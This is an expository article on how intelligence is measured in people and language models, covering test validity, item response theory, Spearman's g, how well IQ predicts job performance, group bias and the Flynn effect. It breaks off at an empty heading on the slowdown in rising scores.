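# Measuring human and machine intelligence: how valid the measures are, and whether the data support extrapolation

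## What would make a test of intelligence valid?

Intelligence tests score a person's answers to a standard set of mental tasks. The modern form dates from 1905, when the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a method for identifying schoolchildren who needed special teaching. Schools, armies and employers later adopted the idea. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now test computer programs in much the same way. They give a program hundreds or thousands of tasks, score the results, and compare the scores with those of other programs or of people. Whether such scores can be called measures of intelligence depends on the evidence linking them to intelligence, and psychologists have spent a century working out what that evidence should be.

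### No agreed definition

The first obstacle to a valid test of intelligence is that researchers disagree about what the word means. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. For Binet and Simon, intelligence was judgement, or good sense; for the psychologist Lewis Terman, abstract thinking; for Howard Gardner, solving problems or making products that a culture values; and for Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, solving hard problems. A tester using Terman's definition would write logic puzzles, while one using Gardner's would need a different test for each culture.

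Legg and Hutter think the disagreement is shallower than it looks. They find three recurring features: an agent interacts with an environment, it succeeds or fails at some goal, and it adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these into their own definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is closer to the definitions from the AI researchers on their list, most of whom mention goals or environments, than to Terman's, which mentions neither. They also produced a mathematical version, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes as a single number for performance in decision making. It cannot serve as a test because no one can calculate that number exactly.

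The psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), proposed to start without an agreed definition: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow and meant it to hold only until observation allowed psychologists to extend it. The everyday word covers far more than the tests do, and Boring mentions competent army surgeons who scored low. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that people mistake an intelligence test for something like a ruler because its results are numbers. Length was different, he wrote, because people had already learned to isolate it in any object.

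### Language models and benchmarks

Most AI systems that researchers now test are language models, programs that calculate how probable each possible next piece of a text is. A model writes by choosing a likely piece, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation, which lets it answer questions and produce computer code. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and developers adjust the numbers again to make such attempts more likely. Reasoning models, common since late 2024, are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering.

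A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of benchmark design, uses the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. A model earns a point for each answer that exactly matches the correct one.

### Constructs and reliability

Psychologists treat intelligence as a construct, a quality that a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance. If intelligence were instead defined as whatever the tests test, every intelligence test would be valid by definition, and two tests that ranked the same people differently would have to measure two intelligences. GSM8K uses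 word problems scored by exact match as a proxy for its construct, multi-step mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that a reliable benchmark is only a means of finding out what a model can do.

Reliability is how consistent scores are across repeated measurements. If two hundred adults take a vocabulary test on Monday and an equivalent one on Friday, the correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the test's reliability. (A correlation is 1 when two measures rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.) Classical test theory treats each score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variance in scores, a measure of their spread, that comes from real differences between people. The typical error equals the standard deviation, another measure of spread,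 times the square root of one minus the reliability. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.9, that is 15 × √0.1, a little under 5 points.

A language model often chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Bean and colleagues note that small changes in a question's wording can also change the answer. If a model has a 70% chance of success on each of 100 independent questions, its score will typically differ from 70% by √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points, so a three-point lead on such a benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

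High reliability is not evidence of validity. A tape measure gives almost the same head circumference every time, but that doesn't make head circumference a valid measure of intelligence.

### Criterion validity and construct validity

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test, and checking it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who sets workers a task with blocks and cares only whether high scorers do the job better. Similarly, a tester could check whether models that score higher on a coding benchmark also write more of the changes that working programmers accept into their software.

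The method works less well when the outcome is itself a doubtful measure. Binet's scale first won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, psychologists trusted the tests more than the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl write that if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 (intelligence quotient, where 100 is average) was stupid, psychologists would ask what was holding back the child's schoolwork or distorting the teachers' view. Cronbach and Meehl compare this change to the history of the thermometer. People first valued the mercury column because it rose when things felt hotter. It then gave more regular results than touch did, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for intelligence tests, which have never had as strong a theory behind them.

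Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an invented test, X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any claim about what it measures. But if an investigator proposes that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone else could propose that it measures academic ambition. The investigator therefore looks for results that the two interpretations would predict differently. In the example, anxiety explains, as ambition does not, why X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims.

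The same approach works for GSM8K. A high score might mean that a model reasons in several steps, or that it has memorised the answers. To distinguish the two, a tester can change the names and numbers in the problems. The score should fall only a little if the model reasons, but a great deal if it relies on memory.

Later theorists made criterion evidence part of construct validity. Samuel Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself, because scores depend on who answers and in what setting as well as on the questions. His earlier *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) describes validity as "a matter of degree, not all or none".

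Messick names two main threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where a test is too narrow, as a vocabulary test alone would be for measuring intelligence. Bean and colleagues give an example for machines. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not show how the model handles larger numbers. The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where something extraneous affects the scores. Heavy reading demands lower a poor reader's mark in science, and a pupil who already knows the passage in a comprehension test gets a mark that is too high. A language model's score can be lower because of a strict rule about answer format, or higher because the questions were in its training text.

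### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Even a valid score supports only some kinds of arithmetic. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information, and temperature illustrates the main types.

- **Ordinal.** Someone dips a hand into three basins of water and labels them 1, 2 and 3 from coldest to hottest. Only the order carries information, so 1, 5 and 40 would do equally well.
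- **Interval.** On the Celsius scale, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in temperature. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps stay equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. The zero is a convention, however, so ratios mean nothing: 20 is twice 10, but 68 is not twice 50.
- **Ratio.** The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, so ratios have a meaning. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is going from about 283 to 293 kelvin, a rise of 3.5%.

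Stevens counted intelligence scales as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and psychologists still dispute how near they come. The dispute matters when averages are compared. If the two pupils in class A score 0 and 9, and the two in class B score 4 each, class A has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. Replacing every score with its square root changes no pupil's rank, but the averages become 1.5 for class A and 2 for class B. If the scores are only ordinal, nothing makes the original numbers more correct than their square roots. Averages of a language model's scores on several benchmarks carry the same risk. Stevens did not want to outlaw averaging ordinal scores, which often proves useful in practice, but he advised caution about conclusions that rest on it.

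### Item response theory

A percentage of correct answers also mixes up the test-taker with the test, since 60% on hard questions may take more ability than 90% on easy ones. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that separate the two by estimating ability and difficulty together from the record of right and wrong answers. The two-parameter model gives the chance of a correct answer as

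P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where exp(x) is the number 2.718… raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty share one scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The letter a is the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance rises with ability. With a = 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 73% of the time, and a test-taker two units above succeeds 88% of the time.

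| Ability minus difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The formula can also be used to estimate a test-taker's ability, by finding the value that makes their answers most likely. For example, a test-taker might get a question of difficulty 0 right and one of difficulty 2 wrong, both with a = 1. The chance of that result is 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.44 if their ability is 0, and the same if it is 2. The chance is highest, at 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53, if their ability is 1, so 1 is the best estimate. Real analyses do this for all test-takers and all questions at once. A common extension adds a minimum chance of success to account for guessing, which is about 25% on a question with four equally plausible options. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) includes this extension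 among its models.

The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, so the zero is a convention, as it is in Celsius, and "twice as able" has no meaning. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fixes the scale in a common way, by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Its test-takers are language models and a safe response counts as correct, so "ability" means a tendency to respond safely. The formula can describe any trait that raises the chance of giving the answers scored as correct. A good fit therefore cannot show on its own that the trait is intelligence.

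### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the construct in the same way in two groups, so that investigators can compare their scores. Suppose two groups are equally good at arithmetic and take a test of word problems in English, which one group speaks fluently and the other has only begun to learn. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* models such a case by adding a term for group membership inside the IRT formula. Let a = 1 and let everyone's ability equal the difficulty of the questions. The fluent group then answers 50% of the questions correctly on average. If the language burden is equivalent to one extra unit of difficulty, the learners answer 27% correctly. On a test of twenty questions, the average scores are 10 and 5.4, and a reader who took them as measures of arithmetic ability would wrongly conclude that the fluent group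 is better at arithmetic.

To check for invariance, investigators test whether people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. Different group averages alone do not prove that invariance fails, because groups can differ in ability. The check is circular because the estimate of ability comes from the same questions. Investigators usually avoid this by using anchor items, which are questions they already have reason to think are fair to both groups.

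With language models, the groups can be languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fits its IRT models separately to language models' answers in each language, so a question's difficulty and discrimination can be compared across languages. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that IRT ability estimates are not automatically comparable across groups of respondents.

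People and machines differ far more than two groups of pupils do. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of the questionnaire item "I worry about the future". A language model can agree with it, but anxiety in people presupposes a lasting self and an experience of time, and no one has shown that current models have either. The paper concludes that plausible answers from a model are not enough to make a scale that is well validated in humans valid for the model too. Equal scores on an intelligence test would imply that a person and a model have equal ability only if the questions drew on the same ability in both.

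## What do IQ tests measure, and what do they predict?

An IQ test compares a person's answers with those of other people of the same age. Early scores were based on mental age instead. On Binet and Simon's scale, a child who passed the tasks that six-year-olds usually pass, and nothing harder, had a mental age of six. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. Multiplying the quotient by 100 gives an eight-year-old with a mental age of ten an IQ of 125. The method fails for adults because their performance stops rising with age. A forty-year-old who did as well as the average twenty-year-old would have an IQ of 50.

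Modern tests are still called IQ tests, but their scores aren't quotients. The Wechsler tests, which the American psychologist David Wechsler introduced in 1939, have ten or more subtests. Test-takers define words, do mental arithmetic, arrange blocks to match a pattern, repeat strings of digits, and copy symbols under a time limit. Before releasing a test, the publisher gives it to a norming sample, a large group that matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The publisher ranks the results within each age group, then converts each rank to the score it would have on a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

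| Share of the norming sample scoring lower | Distance from the mean | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 standard deviations below | 70 |
| 16% | 1 below | 85 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 84% | 1 above | 115 |
| 98% | 2 above | 130 |

The bell shape therefore comes from the scoring and isn't evidence that intelligence itself is distributed that way. An IQ of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of the norming sample, not that they have 30% more intelligence than average. This ranking doesn't show whether the step from 100 to 115 represents as much ability as the step from 115 to 130. Norms also go out of date, since raw scores rose by the equivalent of about three IQ points a decade over much of the twentieth century.

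### Spearman's general factor

Adding a vocabulary score to a block-pattern score makes sense only if the two have something in common. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that they probably do. Children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others and to be better at telling musical notes apart. Marks in classics correlated 0.83 with marks in French, and marks in mathematics correlated 0.45 with pitch discrimination. Psychologists have since found positive correlations among nearly all kinds of cognitive tests, a pattern they call the positive manifold.

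Spearman proposed that every test draws on one general ability, g, and on an ability specific to that test. To check this idea, he developed an early form of factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of unobserved variables that could explain a table of correlations. The table below uses invented numbers to show how it works.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Block patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
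| Arithmetic | 0.56 | | |
| Block patterns | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

If the four tests have only a single factor in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Vocabulary's loading squared is then its correlation with arithmetic times its correlation with block patterns, divided by the correlation between arithmetic and block patterns: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. Its loading is therefore 0.8. Dividing vocabulary's three correlations by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for block patterns and 0.5 for digit recall. The two correlations not yet used, those of digit recall with arithmetic and with block patterns, match the products of these loadings: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

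A test's squared loading is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, an average of 43.5%. In real batteries g typically accounts for 40 to 50%. When a group of Scottish people took eleven Wechsler subtests, the loadings ran from 0.83 for vocabulary to 0.48 for copying symbols, and their squares averaged 48%. These percentages describe differences between people, not the makeup of any one person's mind. An overall Wechsler IQ correlates above 0.95 with a g score from the same subtests, so for most purposes the two are interchangeable.

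Real correlation tables rarely fit one factor exactly. If g were the only ability the tests shared, block design and object assembly (a kind of jigsaw) would correlate at 0.70 × 0.56 = 0.39 in the Scottish data, the product of their loadings. The observed correlation was 0.58, presumably because both tasks also need spatial skill. Spearman's critics, among them Cyril Burt and Louis Thurstone, found many groups of tests with extra correlations like this, and Spearman reluctantly accepted that such groups share abilities other than g.

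The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which now guides many test designers, has three levels: about seventy narrow abilities, such as spelling, at the bottom, about ten broad abilities above them, and general intelligence, or g, at the top. Two of the broad abilities come from Raymond Cattell's work in the 1940s: fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge gained through education and experience. In line with this model, modern tests report scores for several broad abilities as well as one IQ. Cattell's student John Horn worked in the same tradition but did not accept g.

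### Three explanations of the same correlations

Factor analysis can summarise a table of correlations without revealing what caused them. Spearman thought g was a kind of mental energy. Later candidates for the cause of g include mental speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), agree that these play a major role in intelligence, but point out that psychologists have not settled on any one of them as the cause.

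Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman, showed that the correlations between test scores could arise without a general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 small processes, and strength in one is unrelated to strength in another. If each test uses 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25, half of what each uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to this sampling theory. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they ought to use few processes. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. And brain damage can destroy one specific ability, whereas damage to widely shared processes should do general harm. A defender of Thomson could reject the assumption behind the first two objections,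 that one can tell which processes a task uses by looking at it, but the third is harder to answer.

Van der Maas and colleagues propose a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help each other to grow. A child with a better short-term memory learns better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They borrow their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

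dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ is its speed of growth, Kᵢ is the ceiling it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps it grow. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so every ability ends up above its own ceiling by an amount that depends on all the others. The main simulation has 16 abilities with an average ceiling of 3, and every M is 0.05. The typical final level is 12, the solution of x = 3 + 15 × 0.05x. Raising one ability's ceiling by 1 raises its final level by 1.14 and that of each of the other fifteen by 0.19.

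They simulated 1,000 people whose ceilings were uncorrelated. The final scores were also uncorrelated when abilities did not help one another, but when they did, the scores correlated at about 0.5 and a one-factor model then fitted them well. A separate simulation with a built-in general factor, in which the ceilings were correlated and the abilities did not help one another, gave nearly the same results. Under mutualism, two people could have equal g scores, one because of an exceptional memory and the other because of a gift for language.

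Correlations from a single round of testing cannot settle the matter, because some versions of mutualism and the one-factor model imply exactly the same table. (The same limit applies to the general factor that researchers extract from AI models' benchmark scores.) Other evidence could help:

- **Biology.** A single measurable property of the brain that closely tracked g would favour a real general ability. The long failure to find one counts somewhat against it.
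- **Growth over time.** If abilities help each other, people with larger vocabularies should later gain more in reasoning, and the reverse. Longitudinal data have shown both effects, and a mutualism model fitted them better than a g model did. An unmeasured influence such as good schooling could still be driving both.
- **Experiments.** Teaching one ability and checking whether the others improve would test mutualism most directly.
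- **Early childhood.** Nancy Bayley found in 1949 that scores from the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at 18. Mutualism predicts this, since abilities begin unrelated. But tests for infants use such different tasks that the other theories could accommodate it too.

### School grades and job performance

IQ scores can be useful predictors whichever explanation is right. They predict school results fairly well, as expected of tests that began in schools. In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association put the correlation between IQ and school grades at about 0.50, so IQ accounts for about a quarter of the variance in grades. Other influences, including effort and teaching, account for the rest.

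The standard estimate of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance was long 0.51, from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. The two sides disagree mainly about a statistical correction.

The figure of 0.51 came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of studies of the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). In jobs of medium complexity, the average observed correlation between scores and supervisors' ratings was only 0.28. Hunter corrected this correlation twice, first for error in the ratings, which lowers any correlation with them. Hunter took the ratings' reliability to be 0.60, and dividing 0.28 by √0.60 gives 0.36.

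The second correction was for range restriction. A firm can compare test scores with performance only among the people it employs. If it has turned away low scorers, those who remain have similar scores, and the correlation among them is lower than it would be among all applicants. The usual correction needs a ratio, U, which is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores:

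corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled the employees from all the jobs and treated them as the applicants for each one. The standard deviation of scores within a job was then 0.67 times the pooled figure, so U was about 1.5. Putting 0.36 into the formula gives 0.50, which matches the published 0.51 to within rounding.

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but dispute the value of U. No employer in these studies had used the GATB to hire, and in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested people who already had the job. Hiring by another method narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that the method correlates with the test. If employers hire the top 30% of applicants based on an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation of test scores among those hired is 0.90 times that among all applicants. For this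 ratio to fall to 0.67, the hiring method would have to correlate at least 0.8 with the test, which Sackett and colleagues consider implausible for nearly every firm in the data.

They therefore do not correct for range restriction. Without that correction, the estimate falls from 0.51 back to 0.36. Including jobs of every complexity, as well as later GATB studies and two European reviews, lowers it to 0.31. They acknowledge that omitting the correction may produce a slight underestimate.

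If scores and performance both follow normal curves, a correlation of 0.51 means that the higher-scoring of two random applicants will be the better worker about 67% of the time. With a correlation of 0.31, this falls to about 60%.

### Replies to the lower estimate

Some critics think that range restriction occurred even where employers did not use the test in hiring. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023), by Cucina and Hayes, cites a review of clerical jobs in which the observed correlation was 0.21 when researchers tested existing employees and 0.23 when they tested people first and measured performance later. The small difference suggests that range restriction was similar in both kinds of study. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* adds that ability has long been among the most valued predictors in hiring, so it may well have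 influenced who got the jobs. It also objects that Sackett and colleagues did not control for job complexity, even though ability tests predict performance better in complex jobs.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues reply in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (2023) that the review of clerical jobs did not separate studies where employers used the test to hire from studies where they did not. A 1984 review that did so found average correlations of 0.34 for existing employees, 0.30 for people hired without the test, and 0.26 where employers had used it. They also cite a reanalysis of the original GATB reports, which put the ratio of standard deviations at 0.77 instead of Hunter's 0.67. After adjusting for the difference between a workforce and a pool of applicants, they get 0.86. That ratio would raise 0.36 to about 0.41 by the formula above, so some correction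 may be due even on the original data, though a much smaller one than Hunter's.

Cucina and Hayes argue that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of performance, which is a different objection and, on the evidence, a stronger one. Ratings depend on how much of the work a supervisor sees and on social factors in the workplace. In one set of studies they reanalysed, ability correlated 0.49 with hands-on tests of job tasks but only 0.27 with ratings, before correction for range restriction. In a large US Army project, the corrected correlation was 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency and 0.15 with a factor based on ratings. However, the proficiency measure included written tests of job knowledge, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on another. Ability also predicts training results, with a corrected correlation of about 0.55 across ten Navy schools and 26,097 trainees.

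Sackett and colleagues agree with much of this. They say that their estimate applies only to supervisors' ratings of overall performance, and that ability is probably an important predictor of learning and technical skill. How well IQ predicts job performance therefore depends on how performance is measured.

The correlation between test scores and job performance may also have fallen over time. *A contemporary look at the relationship between general cognitive ability and job performance* (2024) combines 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people, and finds an observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) find a steep decline across 649 correlations from four periods, which they attribute to rising education. When employers require a degree,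 applicants differ less in ability, which lowers the correlation. If they are right, ability could still matter as much as ever to the work itself. Cucina and Hayes find the decline puzzling, because jobs have become more complex and ability should matter more in complex jobs. In 2025, Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, which supports the use of such tests in hiring and admissions.

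### What the tests leave out

IQ tests consist mostly of short problems with known answers. They do not measure whether someone can persuade a hostile meeting, finish a year-long project or come up with a question worth studying. They don't even cover every ability in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, since testers often treat reading, writing and mathematical knowledge as school achievement. Binet and Simon stressed how diverse intelligence was and thought a number could not capture it. In Messick's terms, a test with these gaps underrepresents intelligence in the everyday sense, though it may represent g well.

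A test can predict qualities that its questions do not cover. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* disputes the belief that scores are unrelated to creativity or leadership. It also describes all cognitive ability tests, including intelligence tests, as measures of acquired knowledge and skill, which is a reason not to treat an IQ score as a measure of inborn capacity.

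Other methods pick up information that ability tests miss. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ranks structured interviews first, with a revised validity of 0.42, ahead of job knowledge tests at 0.40 and ability tests at 0.31. Employers can also combine methods, and the average validity across all combinations of up to five methods was 0.47 with the revised figures, compared with 0.51 with the old ones.

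Psychologists disagree about how much to rely on a test score when making decisions about an individual. *On the usefulness of testing intelligence* (2025) responds to critics who want to abandon standardised intelligence tests. It accepts some of their concerns about measurement error and the influence of a person's circumstances, but argues that relying only on non-standardised methods would make professional judgements more subjective and error-prone.

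### Bias between groups

Early testers gave critics good reason to suspect bias. During the First World War the US Army tested about 1.75 million men, and some questions depended on familiarity with American culture. Henry Goddard, who translated Binet's test into English, used scores to argue that people he called feeble-minded should not have children. Eugenicists cited such tests to support forced sterilisation laws, under which American states sterilised more than 60,000 people.

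Researchers now use "bias" in two senses. A test is biased as a measurement if it lacks measurement invariance, and biased as a predictor if people with equal scores later perform differently depending on their group. A gap between group averages does not establish either kind of bias. In the 2023 table from Sackett and colleagues, the gap between Black and White Americans on ability tests is 0.79 standard deviations, or about 12 IQ points. The figure does not show what causes the gap, and a strong scientific consensus rejects the racial hierarchies that some early testers inferred from such gaps.

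The American Psychological Association's task force concluded in 1996 that IQ tests, as predictors, did not seem to be biased against African Americans. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing* also argues against the charge of predictive bias. Critics can reply that the outcome being predicted may also be biased. If supervisors underrate the same people a test underrates, the test will appear to predict fairly.

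Accurate prediction also does not guarantee that the questions are fair, because measurement error can hide unfairness. Suppose a test has fair questions and a reliability of 0.8, and two groups average 100 and 88. Among people who score 100, the best estimate of true ability is 100 in the first group but 88 + 0.8 × 12 = 97.6 in the second, because a score well above a group's average is more likely to include good luck. A single prediction formula would therefore slightly overpredict the second group's performance. If the questions were somewhat unfair to that group, the two errors could cancel, and the predictions would look unbiased. So investigators also have to check the questions themselves, using the methods for measurement invariance.

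Even a test with neither kind of bias can exclude most of a lower-scoring group. With a gap of 0.79 standard deviations, a cut-off that admits 16% of White applicants admits about 4% of Black applicants. Employers have generally believed that giving ability tests less weight would reduce this disparity but greatly lower predicted performance. Berry, Lievens and colleagues reopened the question in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, because that belief rested on older, higher estimates of the tests' validity. If the true validity is closer to 0.31 than to 0.51, employers lose less predicted performance by relying more on other methods.

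## Can IQ scores from different generations be compared?

When a publisher updates the norms of an IQ test, it can check whether the population's performance has changed by giving the same people the old and new versions. If they average 100 on the new version and 106 on one normed twenty years earlier, the population's average has risen by about 6 points in that time. In 1984 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, collected many such comparisons from the United States. They implied a rise of 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points a decade, according to the magazine Reason. Researchers found similar rises in other countries, and the pattern, now known as the Flynn effect, is the longest trend in measured intelligence.

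### A century of rising scores

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, roughly agree on how fast IQ scores have risen on average. In 2014, Lisa Trahan and colleagues combined 285 studies of 14,031 people who had taken two tests with norms from different years. They found a gain of 2.31 points a decade, or 2.93 without the older data, according to *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023).

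The other meta-analysis, *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015), covers more countries and a longer period. It combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Overall IQ rose by 2.8 points a decade, a total of about two standard deviations. Scores on crystallised tests, which draw on knowledge, rose by 2.1 points a decade. Scores on fluid tests, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern of shapes, rose by 4.1. If people had simply learned more facts at school, the knowledge tests should have shown the larger gains.

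IQ scores rose at different rates in different periods and places. They rose by 0.8 points a decade in the early twentieth century, 7.2 from the 1920s to 1935, 2.1 from then until 1947, 3.0 until 1976 and 2.3 after that. Children in rural Kenya gained about 18 points a decade between 1984 and 1998.

### The average person of 1900

Projecting a gain of 3 points a decade back from 2000 gives the average person of 1900 an IQ of 70 by the norms of 2000. At the rate for fluid tests, the average would be 59. Even at the slower rate, half the population of 1900 would have scored below 70, a common threshold for diagnosing intellectual disability, compared with about 2% of people now. The psychologist Ulric Neisser similarly calculated that Americans in 1932 averaged 80 by later norms. He wrote that nearly a quarter of them "would have appeared to be 'deficient'", in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's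 *Flynn effect*.

Flynn thought such a conclusion absurd, since people of that time ran farms, firms and governments and had no trouble following the rules of a ball game. The gains that Pietschnig and Voracek measured varied in pace but still add up to about 30 points in a century, so the absurdity does not come from extending a straight line too far. If the conclusion is wrong, the mistake must be in treating the two generations' scores as measures of the same thing.

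Flynn's explanation of the gains changed over the years. In 1984 he suspected sampling errors or growing familiarity with tests. By 1994 he accepted that people might have become better at a particular kind of abstract problem-solving, though not more intelligent. Later he drew attention to a Wechsler subtest that asks how two things, such as dogs and rabbits, are alike. A person in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. Flynn thought modern schooling and work had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, whereas their great-grandparents had used their minds on practical matters.

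His figures for American children fit this account. Between 1947 and 2002, scores rose by about 24 points on the similarities subtest but by an average of only about 3 points on vocabulary, arithmetic and general information. Vocabulary has one of the highest g loadings, so a large rise in g should have raised vocabulary scores too.

### Testing for invariance across cohorts

Flynn's comparison of subtests is an informal check for measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to ability in the same way in both groups. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, carried out a formal one. They used a model in which each subtest score depends on an underlying ability:

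score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the model's scale, where zero is usually the average of one cohort. If the test is invariant, the intercepts and loadings are the same in both cohorts, and only the average ability can differ.

Researchers can test this assumption. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on g and block patterns a loading of 0.6, a rise of one standard deviation in average g should raise the two scores by 0.8 and 0.6 standard deviations. If vocabulary instead rises by 0.2 and block patterns by 0.9, no change in g can account for both. The same reasoning applies to a model with several broad abilities. Researchers fit the model to both cohorts twice, once with the intercepts free to differ and once with them forced to be equal. If the second version fits much worse, the test is not invariant.

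Wicherts and colleagues applied this method, multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, to five sets of data. Three were Dutch: adults' scores on the Wechsler test from 1967 to 1999, scores on an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995, and children's scores from 1982 to 1993. The other two were previously published results from Estonia and Denmark. They concluded that invariance did not hold. On some subtests, people of equal ability would score differently depending on their cohort, by the same amount at every level of ability.

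The gains therefore combine changes in ability with changes in how the tests work, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed. Part of the rise may still be real, because some subtests showed no bias and even a biased one can reflect improvement in a narrow skill. The problem doesn't affect comparisons between people of the same generation.

*To g or Not to g?* reaches a similar result for 1,187 American children who took three versions of the Wechsler test between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose more than g loadings would predict on non-verbal subtests and less on verbal ones. However, non-verbal IQ appeared to gain more than verbal IQ only when the researchers compared versions of the test. When they compared birth cohorts, verbal IQ appeared to gain slightly more.

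### Slowdown and reversal

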